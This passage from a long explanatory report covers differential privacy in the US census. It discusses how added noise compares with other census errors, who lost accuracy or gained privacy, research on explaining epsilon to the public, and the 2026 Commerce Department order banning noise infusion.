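The city's health department would never notice the error, but in the town's figure it could look like either an unusually healthy old population or an emergency. The same problem had produced Emporia's impossible-looking teenage pregnancy rate in the first demonstration file. Averaging over several years of deaths would not help much, because every year's rate would use the same wrong population count.

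Small racial groups face this problem wherever they live. The median inhabited block has 23 residents, so an error of 3 can exceed a group's whole population there. Kenny and colleagues found the largest errors for Hispanic and multiracial residents. This is partly because the system adds noise separately to the counts of Hispanic White, Hispanic Black and other Hispanic residents, and the noise accumulates in the total. Post-processing removes much of this noise, but errors for Hispanic residents remained larger than for other groups.

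How much accuracy rural areas lost depends on the figure. The final system kept county totals accurate to within about 2 people on average, so even a county of 1,000 people has a usable total. Within a county, small blocks and precincts tended to gain 2 or 3 people at the expense of large ones, so a hamlet's official population might be less accurate but larger. The losses are more serious in detailed figures about a few dozen people, such as the number of children in a village or the makeup of a small school district.

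To see how such errors could affect school funding, Sojourner and Van Riper estimated each district's share of Title I, the federal programme for disadvantaged pupils, from the published 2010 tables and again from a version with differential privacy. The two estimates differed by 9.0 percent on average, and by much more in small districts. The average gives a district with 50 pupils the same weight as New York City, so it doesn't show the effect on the typical pupil.

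There is little evidence on tribal areas. The National Congress of American Indians raised the new system with the Bureau's director in 2020. Kenny and colleagues point out that even with the Bureau's separate branch for tribal land, an individual reservation may not match any single unit in the hierarchy, which likely makes its errors larger. They did not estimate errors for individual reservations.

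The nearest test comes from Arizona, where Duchin presented experiments to the state's redistricting commission in *Privacy, Census Data, and Arizona Redistricting*. The experiments included Navajo County, where 42 percent of the 107,449 residents are American Indian. MGGG's *Differential Privacy and Redistricting*, a summary by Duchin's research group, says that differential privacy would have a minimal effect on the commission's work there and in the much larger Pima County. This is good evidence about electoral districts, since even a Navajo County commission district has about 21,500 people, but it doesn't show whether the data would be accurate enough for a tribal government that wants to know how many young children live in a community of 200.

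### Noise beside other census errors

The confidential census file already contains many errors, because census takers miss some people, count others twice and put some homes in the wrong location. The Bureau's researchers estimated that, for the average block, missed and wrongly included people cause an error of 5.5 people, and other mistakes, such as wrong locations, cause an error of 1.5. Kenny and colleagues compared these figures with the new system's error of 4.9 people. The squares of independent errors add, so the total error rises from √(5.5² + 1.5²), or 5.7 people, to √(5.5² + 1.5² + 4.9²), or 7.5. The privacy system therefore increased the typical error in a block's population by about a third.

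This average combines small blocks with large ones, where errors were bigger. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, missed and wrongly included people caused an average error of only 0.4 people. In blocks with more than 1,000 residents, the average was 14.5. Noise of a few people is therefore the main source of error in the smallest blocks but a minor one in the largest. In whole counties, it is negligible compared with the average uncertainty of 960 people that the Bureau reported for 2010.

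Other census errors also affect groups unequally. The Bureau estimated that the 2020 census undercounted Black residents by 3.3 percent and Hispanic residents by 5 percent, according to Kenny and colleagues. In a city with 10,000 Hispanic residents, an undercount at the national rate would leave out 500 people, many times more than the noise would add or remove. Changing epsilon could not restore them to the count, so better counting would help large minority communities far more than less noise would.

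But that comparison does not justify the noise. The Bureau tries to prevent undercounting, whereas it deliberately adds noise to a completed count. Kenny and colleagues suggest that courts may see the two as different in kind. An added error needs its own justification, however large the existing errors are, and here the justification has to be the privacy it provides.

The best-known comparison of noise with existing error also concerns Title I. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022) simulated how the programme would divide its money if school districts' poverty estimates varied as much as the Bureau says they may. They then repeated the simulation with added noise at an epsilon of 0.1, a much stronger privacy guarantee than the census had. For each simulation, they added up the money that districts lost because of errors in the data.

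Existing errors cost the losing districts $1.06 billion, and the noise added about $50 million. The existing errors particularly disadvantaged marginalized groups, so a debate limited to the noise would miss most of the unfairness. In *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"* (2023), Cui, Gong and colleagues objected that the simulation treated each published estimate as the centre of the range of possible true values. An unusually high estimate is probably too high and an unusually low one too low, so the true values should lie closer together than the estimates do. They tried two standard corrections for this.

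| Method | Loss from existing data error | Loss with added noise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | $1.058 billion | $1.109 billion | 4.8% |
| Hudson-Berger correction | $1.060 billion | $1.110 billion | 4.7% |
| Morris-Lysy correction | $2.385 billion | $2.429 billion | 1.8% |

One of the corrections more than doubles the estimate of the existing loss, but the loss from the noise stays between $44 million and $51 million. So the conclusion that noise adds little to the total is fairly robust. It is consistent with Sojourner and Van Riper's average of 9 percent, because a large percentage error in a tiny district involves little money. Steed's team tested a hypothetical method on poverty estimates, not the system the Bureau used for the 2020 census. In Nextgov's *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022), co-author Alessandro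 Acquisti cautioned against overgeneralizing the results.

Changing the funding rules can reduce both kinds of error. For example, the programme could average several years' poverty estimates, so that one bad estimate would matter less. The team's replication code, *Impacts of Uncertainty & Differential Privacy on Title I*, also tests different eligibility thresholds and provisions that protect districts from sudden cuts. Lawmakers could adopt such changes without asking the Bureau to weaken its privacy protection.

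### Did the people who lost accuracy gain privacy?

*Fair Decision Making using Privacy-Protected Data* (2019) describes earlier research that distinguishes fairness in who receives privacy from fairness in who loses accuracy. The 2020 system treated people equally in a formal sense, since the same epsilon applied to everyone, but its effects on accuracy were unequal. A large city's statistics lost almost no accuracy, while a hamlet's became much less reliable.

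In the Bureau's tests of the reconstruction attack, the practical benefit of the guarantee also varied, and was greatest for people whose race or Hispanic origin differed from that of most others on their block. Most other people's answers were easy to guess anyway. Kenny and colleagues predicted the race of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and the makeup of their blocks. The error rate was 10.0 percent using the 2010 tables and 9.9 percent using the 12.2 file, so the noise left most voters' race as easy to guess as before.

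To some extent, the same people lost accuracy and gained privacy. The noise that hides the answers of a block's only Asian resident also makes the count of Asian residents unreliable. But the loss affects more people than the gain. If a town's Asian residents want accurate figures to argue for a service, the noise hurts all of them, though only those who live mainly among people of other races gain much privacy. The studies measured errors and did not survey members of such groups about whether they would have preferred accuracy or privacy.

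School funding divides gains and losses in another way, between districts, although Abowd and Schmutte treated it as a single national trade-off. Noise that takes money from one poor district gives it to another, so of two families with the same privacy guarantee, one may live in a district that gains money and the other in a district that loses it.

Counts for some people became less accurate without improving anyone's privacy. The shift of residents out of mixed precincts in the counts came largely from post-processing and the Bureau's choice of which areas to favour, neither of which the privacy guarantee required. Post-processing helped users overall by cutting the average error in a block's population from 39.1 people to 4.9. But the later BlueDown method showed that part of the remaining loss was avoidable.

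Avoiding noise altogether can also hurt small groups, because an agency may then have to publish less about them. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's ban was already beginning to affect the availability and detail of data after two months.

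## 2019 to 2025: attempts to explain epsilon

Data users could measure how much accuracy they lost to the noise in the 2020 census. It was harder to tell residents how much privacy protection they gained, because epsilon has no unit and doesn't correspond to any event in a person's life. Some researchers ran experiments on how to explain differential privacy to the people it protects. Others studied why the Census Bureau's own explanations had made many of its critics angrier.

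### Descriptions that leave epsilon out

In *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles ran two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Respondents imagined giving either their salary to a pay transparency initiative or their medical records to a research charity. In the first survey, 1,216 people marked the kinds of leak they would want to know more about before sharing. The last column of the table applies to organizations that, like the Census Bureau, collect exact answers and add noise only to what they publish.

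| Possible leak | Respondents who cared | Does noise in the published figures prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another organization receives the data | 60.3% | No |
| The organization running the project sees the data | 55.3% | No |
| Hackers break in | 52.1% | No |
| An analyst at the organization sees the data | 43.5% | No |
| Published charts reveal someone's data | 40.8% | Yes |
| Police obtain the data with a court order | 39.8% | No |

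The researchers then told people how likely the leaks they cared about were. Among those worried about hackers, the odds of agreeing to share data were three times as high for people told there was no risk of a hack as for people told the risk was high. Among those worried about published charts, ruling out the risk made no clear difference. Cummings and colleagues suspect that people saw charts as a proper use of data they had chosen to give. Census noise protects against leaks through published statistics, so it addresses one of the dangers that worried people least, although a charity's charts may seem more harmless than a government's tables.

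For the second survey, the team sorted 76 published descriptions of differential privacy into six types and wrote an example of each. One example called the method the "gold standard", another said that it adds noise, and a third said that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset." None mentioned epsilon, so a reader could not tell a strong guarantee from a nearly worthless one.

Each of 1,208 respondents saw one description or none. Every description made people more confident that at least one kind of leak could not happen, but often it was a kind that adding noise to published figures does not prevent. The "almost no risk" description multiplied the odds of ruling out a hack by 2.6 and the odds of ruling out police access by 1.9. A census agency that used that description would mislead people, because it has to rely on computer security and the law to prevent those leaks.

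None of the six descriptions measurably changed people's willingness to share. An earlier experiment by Xiong and colleagues had found that differential privacy made people more willing to share sensitive data. But that experiment used longer descriptions and excluded respondents who failed its comprehension questions twice, a screening the public does not go through before a census.

### Turning epsilon into odds

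Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, wrote explanations that change with epsilon and tested them on 963 US adults. Respondents imagined a workplace survey that asks whether they feel supported by their manager. They want to answer "no", and the manager may retaliate. The manager knows that everyone else will say "yes" and thinks it equally likely that they will say "yes" or "no". The company adds Laplace noise to the number of "no" answers and gives the manager the result. At an epsilon of 0.5, the explanation reads roughly as follows:

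> If you stay out of the survey, 39 of 100 possible reports will make your manager think you said "no".
>
> If you take part, 61 of 100 possible reports will.

Respondents then judged two statements. The first, that the manager is more likely to think they said "no" if they take part, is true at this epsilon. The second, that the manager is more than twice as likely to think so, is false because 61 is less than twice 39.

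The figures come from a simple calculation. The true count is 1 if the employee takes part and 0 otherwise, so the manager's best rule is to suspect a "no" whenever the reported count is above 0.5. If the employee stays out, noise pushes the reported count above 0.5 with probability ½e^(−ε/2). If the employee takes part, the reported count is above 0.5 with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2).

| Epsilon | Reports out of 100 that point to "no" if you stay out | If you take part | Ratio | Largest ratio epsilon allows (e^ε) |
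|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 | 13 | 55 |

The explanation covers how often the manager will lean towards the truth but not how strongly, which someone deciding whether to risk their job might also want to know. At an epsilon of 4, half of the reports about an employee who takes part would leave the manager 98 percent sure. At 0.5, no report could make the manager more than 62 percent sure.

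The same format works for the census. Suppose an attacker knows every other record and has narrowed your race and Hispanic origin to two equally likely answers. By the earlier calculation for the redistricting file, about 76 of 100 possible sets of noisy counts would point to your true answer if you gave it, compared with 24 if you had given the other one. If the attacker is instead trying to tell which of two blocks in a block group you live on, the numbers are 59 and 41. Those odds are close to the workplace survey's at an epsilon of 0.5, although the epsilon for the block question is 3.2. The odds are therefore a better guide than epsilon for lay readers comparing different systems.

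### What people understood and what they accepted

Some respondents saw the odds as text, and others saw the text with a picture of 100 icons, some coloured in. A third group saw five example reports the manager might receive if they took part and five the manager might receive if they did not. One comparison group read that the manager would get the exact count, and another read a description of differential privacy, adapted from Xiong's experiment, that left out epsilon.

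On a scale from 0 to 2, people who read the odds scored 0.57 points higher on the two statements than people who saw sample reports, and those who also had the picture scored 0.71 points higher. The picture group also did better than people whose manager would get the exact count, which Nanayakkara and colleagues had expected to be the easiest case. People who saw sample reports did worse than the exact-count group. One respondent who saw sample reports asked for "the chances" of a higher number, which the odds provide.

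Yet the sample reports, which people understood least, persuaded the most people to share. They multiplied the odds of sharing by 3.7 compared with the description that left out epsilon, while the odds text multiplied them by 2.5 and the picture by 1.9. An agency that chose its explanation by how many people agreed to take part would therefore have chosen the sample reports.

As epsilon rose, scores on the two statements rose slightly, but the odds that people would share their data fell by about 19 percent for each one-unit increase. This is a sensible response to weaker protection, and it suggests that explaining a large epsilon clearly could lose an agency some support.

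The experiment cannot show whether the public would accept a particular epsilon for the census. Respondents chose only for themselves, about one count, whereas the Bureau chose for everyone, across billions of counts. Half of the experiment imitated a compulsory survey, in which people could only answer truthfully or lie. More people were willing to answer truthfully in that half than in the voluntary version, and one wrote that they "refuse to lie regardless of the outcome." A truthful answer to a compulsory census is therefore weak evidence that someone accepts its privacy protection.

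The explanations also did not cover accuracy. Some respondents wanted their complaint to count so that working conditions would improve, so they might have objected to the noise. Respondents were younger and better educated than the US population, and those who were better with numbers scored higher.

### Why the Bureau's explanations backfired

The Bureau's most vocal critics were people who used its tables. Bouk and boyd, in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*, describe how the Bureau first approached them. In July 2018 it published a notice asking which data they used and for which places. The notice did not mention that the Bureau was planning a major change in how it produced those data. John Abowd announced the plan on a government blog a month later. Many users responded to the notice by saying they needed all of the data.

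danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy examined what went wrong in *Differential Perspectives*, their 2022 essay on the dispute. It draws on boyd's four years of fieldwork, including 47 interviews, and on Sarathy's work on open-source privacy software. boyd and Sarathy argue that the two sides disagreed about what census data are. Government scientists had used noise for 30 years and saw every census figure as an estimate with some error. Many users treated the published figures as facts and did not know that the Bureau had been altering them since 1990.

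Some people in the tables had never answered the census. When a household does not respond, the Bureau may fill in its record using information from a nearby household, a practice the Supreme Court accepted in *Utah v. Evans*. Users knew that the census missed people, but they assumed that the tables matched the answers of everyone who did respond. Differential privacy made this existing uncertainty visible.

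The Bureau expected users to accept the new method once they understood it. It published program code, but most users wanted sample tables they could compare with familiar ones. When they made that comparison, the Bureau told them that the 2010 tables contained errors too. Its scientists thought they were being open, but users told boyd and Sarathy that it felt like a bait-and-switch, because the Bureau was defending new errors by revealing old ones in data it had long asked them to trust.

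The Bureau also tried to keep the appearance of a simple headcount. It required the new system to produce whole, non-negative counts, partly because its other software needed individual records and partly because negative counts would have confused users and judges. This requirement led to the post-processing that biased small counts. It also lost the Bureau the full support of some likely allies. Experts in differential privacy asked for the noisy counts from before post-processing to check the system, and declined to endorse it fully when they could not get them.

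Publishing epsilon gave opponents a number to criticize. A paid expert witness in the Alabama lawsuit told reporters that the inventors of differential privacy considered such a high value "pointless". Nobody could have said this about swapping, because the Bureau kept its settings secret. boyd and Sarathy quote an official from an earlier census dispute who complained that the Bureau produces the material its critics use against it.

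Their account explains well why more communication led to more hostility, but it is less convincing in suggesting that critics were mainly defending an illusion. Kenny and colleagues replied that their research had set out to evaluate a policy. Some of the losses in accuracy they measured, such as those in block populations, were new in 2020, so even a user who fully understood the change had a reason to oppose it. The interviews were also with people already involved in the dispute, while most census users took no part in it. boyd has since written a book about the Bureau's civil servants, *Data Are Made, Not Found*. Hardy (2026) introduces it in *Counted* as the story of people working "increasingly under duress."

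Nanayakkara and Hullman (2022), in *What's Driving Conflicts Around Differential Privacy for the U.S. Census*, write that the two sides also disagreed about what confidentiality means, including whether correctly guessing someone's race from the makeup of the block is a breach. In their 2024 guide for policymakers, Nanayakkara and Hullman add that differential privacy prepares for the worst case, as one would when protecting a whistle-blower, while people often plan for the most likely outcome. A demographer who expects no attack and an official who has to assume a perfectly informed attacker could therefore agree on every number in the tables above and still want different epsilons.

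### Can an agency govern by a number that is hard to interpret?

Some researchers had doubts about epsilon long before the 2020 census. *Small Count Privacy and Large Count Utility in Data Publishing* (2012) argues that nobody can settle on a value "once and for all" for every user and application. An epsilon of about 1.1, which some experts considered acceptable, can still let an attacker become 75 percent sure that a particular person is in the data. The paper proposes setting epsilon to zero, which would leave a census agency with no useful statistics to publish.

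Laud and Pankova (2019), in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing*, conclude that nobody can say in advance how small an epsilon is small enough. In versions of differential privacy that measure how far apart two datasets are, changing the scale of measurement can multiply epsilon by 1,000 while the protection stays the same. They propose translating epsilon into the increase in an attacker's chance of guessing a particular fact.

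As Cyffers argued in defending large epsilons, privacy risk is hard to measure by any method. One reason is that people misjudge how easily scattered facts combine. In 1990, postcode, birth date and sex were together enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. Removing names from a file is easier to explain than epsilon, but the explanation is false if readers can put the names back. Cyffers would therefore shift the burden of proving safety to anyone who offers a method without differential privacy.

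Cyffers also does not think that ordinary people need to interpret epsilon unaided. Few people could say how accurate a medical classifier should be, so experts work it out for them. Cyffers thinks experts should look mainly at epsilon's order of magnitude and at what it covers. For instance, Apple advertised a privacy budget of 1 for its first system but allowed 16 per day, so the total soon became meaningless. Cyffers warns that researchers who compete for a small epsilon will find ways to leave things out of the count, for example by treating sensitive facts as public.

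Cyffers's case against other methods does little to defend the Bureau's choice of epsilon. If epsilon remains high after careful accounting and a search for better algorithms, Cyffers takes this as a sign that strong privacy is not yet possible for the task, or never will be. Thinking in orders of magnitude would not have helped the Bureau's committee much either, because the totals it considered for its demonstration files and final release ran from 4.5 to 19.61, little more than a fourfold range. Differences within that range mattered a great deal to mapmakers and small towns.

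The sceptics are right that a bare epsilon is a poor basis for a public decision, but an agency can start from the odds that someone's record is compromised. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) proposes that the agency first decide how far taking part may raise those odds, then look for an epsilon that keeps to this limit whatever an attacker already knows. If the odds may at most triple, an epsilon of 1.1 is always low enough.

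Accuracy can have its own limit. Before Israel released privacy-protected data from its birth registry, the people responsible agreed with data users on which features of the data had to be preserved when noise was added, according to Nanayakkara and Hullman. Residents and data users can debate limits like these without knowing what epsilon is. But the two limits may be incompatible, and a resident who understands a threefold increase may still think it is too much.

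## 2025 to December 2026: the ban on noise in Commerce Department statistics

The Census Bureau planned to use differential privacy again in 2030. On 4 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick banned it in all of the Bureau's new statistics, along with swapping and other methods that change figures at random. The order listed the methods the Bureau may use but did not replace epsilon with another limit on privacy risk.

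### The campaign for a ban

The groups that wanted a ban complained mainly that noise had cost Republican states political power and that it would hide which residents were not citizens. Dwork and other privacy researchers, who published a joint protest in July 2026, trace the order to two conservative sources. One is Project 2025, a policy programme that the Heritage Foundation drew up for the next Republican president. The other is the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, who now directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

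In August 2025 the Center published an explainer on differential privacy. It argued that the method would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even with a citizenship question on the census form, according to Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) describes a 2025 plan by the same think tank to republish the 2020 results without noise or noncitizens. Republicans in Congress have since introduced legislation and written to the Commerce Secretary in support of a citizenship question for 2030.

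The complaint about political power is wrong about seats in Congress, because the Bureau published every state's total without noise. The complaint about citizenship describes the method correctly, but Section 9 of the census law also forbids publishing figures that identify a person's answers. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told Talking Points Memo that the Center wants exact citizenship data for each block so it can find the noncitizens there. The Center may have meant only that noisy counts would be useless for excluding noncitizens when drawing electoral districts, though its reference to "individuals" fits Abowd's reading better.

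Abowd also said that the first Trump administration's attempt to add a citizenship question, which the Supreme Court blocked in 2019, had made the Bureau determined to strengthen its protections. Citizenship was therefore part of the dispute from early on, although Abowd and his colleagues had given the reconstruction results as the reason for adopting differential privacy.

America First Legal, a law group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, took the complaints to a federal court in Florida in September 2025. The plaintiffs were Representative Byron Donalds, two local Republican youth groups and some of their officers. They asked the court to declare the 2020 census unlawful, order a new report without the privacy methods and forbid differential privacy in the 2030 census. They also challenged imputation, the Bureau's practice of estimating residents it could not reach.

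According to Loyola Law School's summary of *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, a three-judge panel dismissed the suit on 3 February 2026 because the four-year time limit had passed. The plaintiffs filed a new complaint two weeks later. The panel dismissed it on 7 July for lack of standing, meaning they had not shown an injury the court could remedy.

The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court, and the administration opposed them, although it had just banned differential privacy. The Department of Justice's October filing, *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, presents two questions: whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation, and whether they sued in time. Differential privacy is no longer part of either question. Pedroso (2026), in *ICYMI*, reports that a retirees' group and some Florida students, supported by a Democratic-aligned foundation,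 also asked the Court to uphold the dismissal. The Court had apparently not ruled by the end of November.

The judges in Alabama's case found in 2021 that voters had sued too early, before the Bureau released the data, and the Florida judges first found that the plaintiffs had sued too late. Neither court decided whether the Bureau may add noise to redistricting data.

### What the order requires

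The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, applies to the Census Bureau and to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US gross domestic product. It ranks three kinds of protection.

| Method | Definition | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or using ranges | Preferred for every product |
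| Suppression | Redacting particular values | Last resort, if the law prohibits coarsening or if coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability |
| Noise infusion | Adding random values to some entries in a dataset | Never |

This definition of noise infusion does not obviously cover swapping, which exchanges real records without adding random values to them. The Census Bureau settled the question in guidance dated 31 July. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, explained the guidance two days later at the Joint Statistical Meetings, an annual conference. According to *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026), he said that the Bureau had long classed swapping as noise infusion and that swapping changes the values of protected records.

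The guidance also rules out synthetic data (artificial records modelled on real ones) as the final protection for a published product. Staff may still use it for other purposes, such as filling in missing answers. Probabilistic rounding, which randomly rounds a figure up or down, is still allowed outside the 2030 census if the committee that chose epsilon for 2020 approves it for each product.

The order adds a legal review by the agency's director and the department's lawyers, who must evaluate the laws that apply to a product before either agency releases it. In its explainer *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Data Foundation, a non-partisan data policy group, expects these reviews to determine much of the order's practical effect. In July it was still unclear whether the lawyers would clear a product once or review every new edition.

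The department issued the order without inviting public comment, whereas the Bureau had released five demonstration files before it settled on epsilon for 2020. Dwork and her co-signers argue that the department also skipped procedures the law requires, though no court had tested that claim when they made it. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the agencies to ask what technical evidence supported the change and whether they had consulted experts.

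### The case for putting accuracy first

The Commerce Department says it wants to give the public accurate and objective information. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had damaged confidence in its statistics. Eichamer did not respond to a request for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). George Cook, the Census Bureau's acting director, told the August conference that the order meant the Bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected."

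The Data Foundation, which takes no position on whether the order should stand, explains the order's main attraction. Coarsening makes a figure less detailed and suppression removes it, but neither makes it false. If the Bureau reports that a village has between 20 and 29 children, its records show a number in that range. If it reports 26 after adding noise, its records may show 22 or 31. This difference matters to courts and mapmakers, who often treat census counts as exact.

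Officials at the conference also argued that users can see coarsening and suppression and allow for them. This is a strong argument against swapping, whose settings are secret. It is weaker against the 2020 system, because users can calculate the likely error from the published amount of noise, which they can't do for a blank cell.

Agencies can also be too cautious. Nathan Goldschlag, a former Census Bureau economist now at the Economic Innovation Group, recalls that in 2022 the Bureau planned to round wages and withhold more local detail in the public records from its Current Population Survey. It dropped the plan after users objected. Goldschlag thinks officials may reasonably tell the statistical agencies to give more weight to accuracy and detail. But he opposes the ban because the confidentiality laws have not changed, and an agency with fewer ways to comply with them will publish less.

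The demographer Steven Ruggles, a long-standing critic of the 2020 method, supports only part of the case for the ban. In The Center Square's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026), he calls the Bureau's account of the danger from swapping "laughably exaggerated." He also says the Bureau added so little noise in 2020 that the data were "virtually unaffected." If both statements are right, the Bureau did not need differential privacy, but banning it will do little to improve accuracy. Ruggles also rejects the lawsuit's challenge to imputation, because discarding imputed residents would remove the most people from the counts for the South and rural areas.

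### Are coarsened figures more accurate?

Rounding also changes published values, so whether it is more accurate than noise depends on how people use the figures. Suppose a school district contains 100 blocks, each with 3 children under five, and a planner adds up the blocks to estimate how many children will soon start school. The true total is 300. The table compares three ways of protecting the block counts. For a single count, Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.5 has about the same typical error as rounding to the nearest 10 when all final digits are equally common.

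| Method | Published count for each block | Planner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest 10 | Always 0 | 0 |
| Probabilistic rounding | 0 with 70% probability, 10 with 30% | About 300, with a typical error of 46 |
| Laplace noise, epsilon 0.5 | About 3, with a typical error of 2.8 | About 300, with a typical error of 28 |

Ordinary rounding fails here because every error is in the same direction. Adding noise works well here only if the agency keeps negative counts, and the 2020 system did not keep them. A rounded total for the whole district would be accurate, but the agency would also have to publish one for every other area someone might want, and more overlapping totals make it easier to work out individual records.

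The example also shows how little the permitted and prohibited methods can differ. Probabilistic rounding changes each count at random, yet the Bureau classifies it as coarsening, a permitted method. According to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), modern methods often give more accurate data than rounding does, so banning them cannot guarantee accuracy.

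### What less detail would cost

Opponents mainly fear that the Census Bureau will publish much less about small places and small groups. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing useful tools leaves the underlying trade-offs in place. The Population Reference Bureau notes that agencies have generally combined coarsening with other protections.

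The Association of Public Data Users points out that Kansas has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 residents, so even some county figures may be hard to publish. School planners who need the number of children at each age might get only five- or ten-year age groups. Local officials could apply to use the confidential data at a secure research centre, but a small county may have no centre nearby and no staff to send.

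The best estimate of the loss comes from business data. Lars Vilhuber, an economist who helped create the Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, told Talking Points Memo that the team had simulated protecting the indicators by suppressing figures instead of adding noise, and that only about 10 percent of the published figures would have remained. The simulation did not include coarsening, which might preserve some of the other figures in less detail.

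Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves protection closer to the standards of the 1980 census. The Bureau had found in its own tests that the 1980 rules could remove most of the block tables that redistricting needs. Michigan Public reports that Abowd expects coarsening to reduce the detail drastically and is "pretty sure" that most political mapmakers would find the result unusable. Nobody outside the Bureau can check this until the Bureau releases a design for 2030.

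Some people who disliked the 2020 method also object to the ban. Beth Jarosz, vice president of the data users' association, said many of them are "very concerned" because the department took the decision away from experts and the public. Vilhuber distinguishes critics who wanted less noise from those who want to abolish this kind of protection. A larger epsilon or better post-processing could have satisfied the first group, but the order now rules out both for the census.

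### How totals can expose one firm

Coarsening can also fail to protect people. Goldschlag uses County Business Patterns, which counts businesses and their workers by industry and place, to illustrate the Census Bureau's problem. If a county has only one brewery, the number of brewery workers in the county is that firm's confidential figure. If it has two, either owner can subtract their own workforce from the total and learn the competitor's. If it has more and the Bureau withholds the total to be safe, anyone considering opening another brewery has less information.

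Dwork and her co-signers add a case in which nobody has inside knowledge. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing brewery workers by town would expose a single firm, so the Bureau combines the two businesses in each town and the two towns for each kind of business. With invented workforces, the figures look like this:

| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total |
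|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| South Bend | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Published total for the county | 65 | 25 | |

A reader who sees only the four totals can work out that the North Bend brewery has between 25 and 50 workers, but can't narrow the range further. The brewery has at most 50 because the town's two firms have 50 between them, and at least 25 because otherwise the South Bend brewery would need more than the 40 workers in its town.

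The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company are publicly owned. Suppose the Bureau also publishes the number of workers in publicly owned beer businesses, which is 40 + 15 = 55. This total covers two firms, as the others do, but it completes the puzzle:

1. Add the brewing total and the publicly owned total: 65 + 55 = 120. This counts the North Bend brewery twice and both South Bend firms once.
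2. Subtract the South Bend total: 120 − 40 = 80.
3. Halve the result: 80 ÷ 2 = 40, the exact workforce of the North Bend brewery.

Subtraction gives the other three workforces. Rounding reduces the damage but does not prevent it. If the Bureau rounded all five totals to the nearest 10, with fives going up, it would publish 50, 40, 70, 30 and 60. A reader could still work out from those figures that the North Bend brewery has between 38 and 46 workers.

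In County Business Patterns, the Bureau has applied noise by multiplying each firm's employment by a random factor close to 1 before adding up the totals. If the brewery's factor were 1.1, the same subtraction would give 44, and the reader would not know how far that was from the true number. In a total covering many firms, the random changes mostly cancel out.

The example shows that a rule such as "never publish a total for fewer than two firms" is not enough. Staff have to check each table against all the others, and they cannot check against information that outsiders hold. The attack on the 2010 census used the same kind of arithmetic as this example. The order will not necessarily expose firms, because the Bureau must still obey the confidentiality laws and could withhold the fifth total.

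### From the order to the 2030 census

The Bureau of Economic Analysis began to comply within a week, leaving noise out of its 10 June figures on new foreign investment. 404 Media reported that month that the public was already losing access to some information, citing Census Bureau web pages about noise infusion and differential privacy. Some data users feared that the order would also apply to existing publications. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised on 17 August, says the order applies only to new products, so the published 2020 census tables stay as they are.

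Accounts of the August conference seem to disagree about how much data will disappear. Hart, who runs the Data Foundation and attended, reports an assurance that the order would not end any product. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, which relies on audience members' notes, reports that whole datasets would disappear and that officials denied any political aim. Both accounts could be roughly right if a product keeps its name but loses many of its tables. Michael Hawes, who chaired the session for the Bureau, said of the order, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable."

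The American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey of subjects such as income and housing, was an early test of the ban. In August the Bureau postponed the one-year figures for 2025 without giving a new date, and the data users' association called the delay indefinite. The Bureau released the figures on 29 October and now expects to publish the five-year file, which pools several years of answers to cover smaller places, in January 2027. The delay was shorter than many users had feared, but the final effect on detail is still unclear because the survey will change its methods gradually and the first fully compliant five-year file is due in 2029.

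The Census Bureau expects no effect on most of its economic indicators, which it already protects by suppression. It is still looking for a new method for County Business Patterns. Its job and commuting statistics, which include the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, will keep their noise for now because they use state records, and about a dozen of the states' agreements with the Bureau require noise infusion. The 90 percent loss in Vilhuber's simulation is therefore not imminent.

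For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release a demonstration file in mid-2027 and use public comments in its 2028 decisions. A new president could revoke the order in 2029, before the census. But by then staff will have spent years designing a system without noise, and the Bureau has already lost experts to the administration's cuts to the federal workforce.

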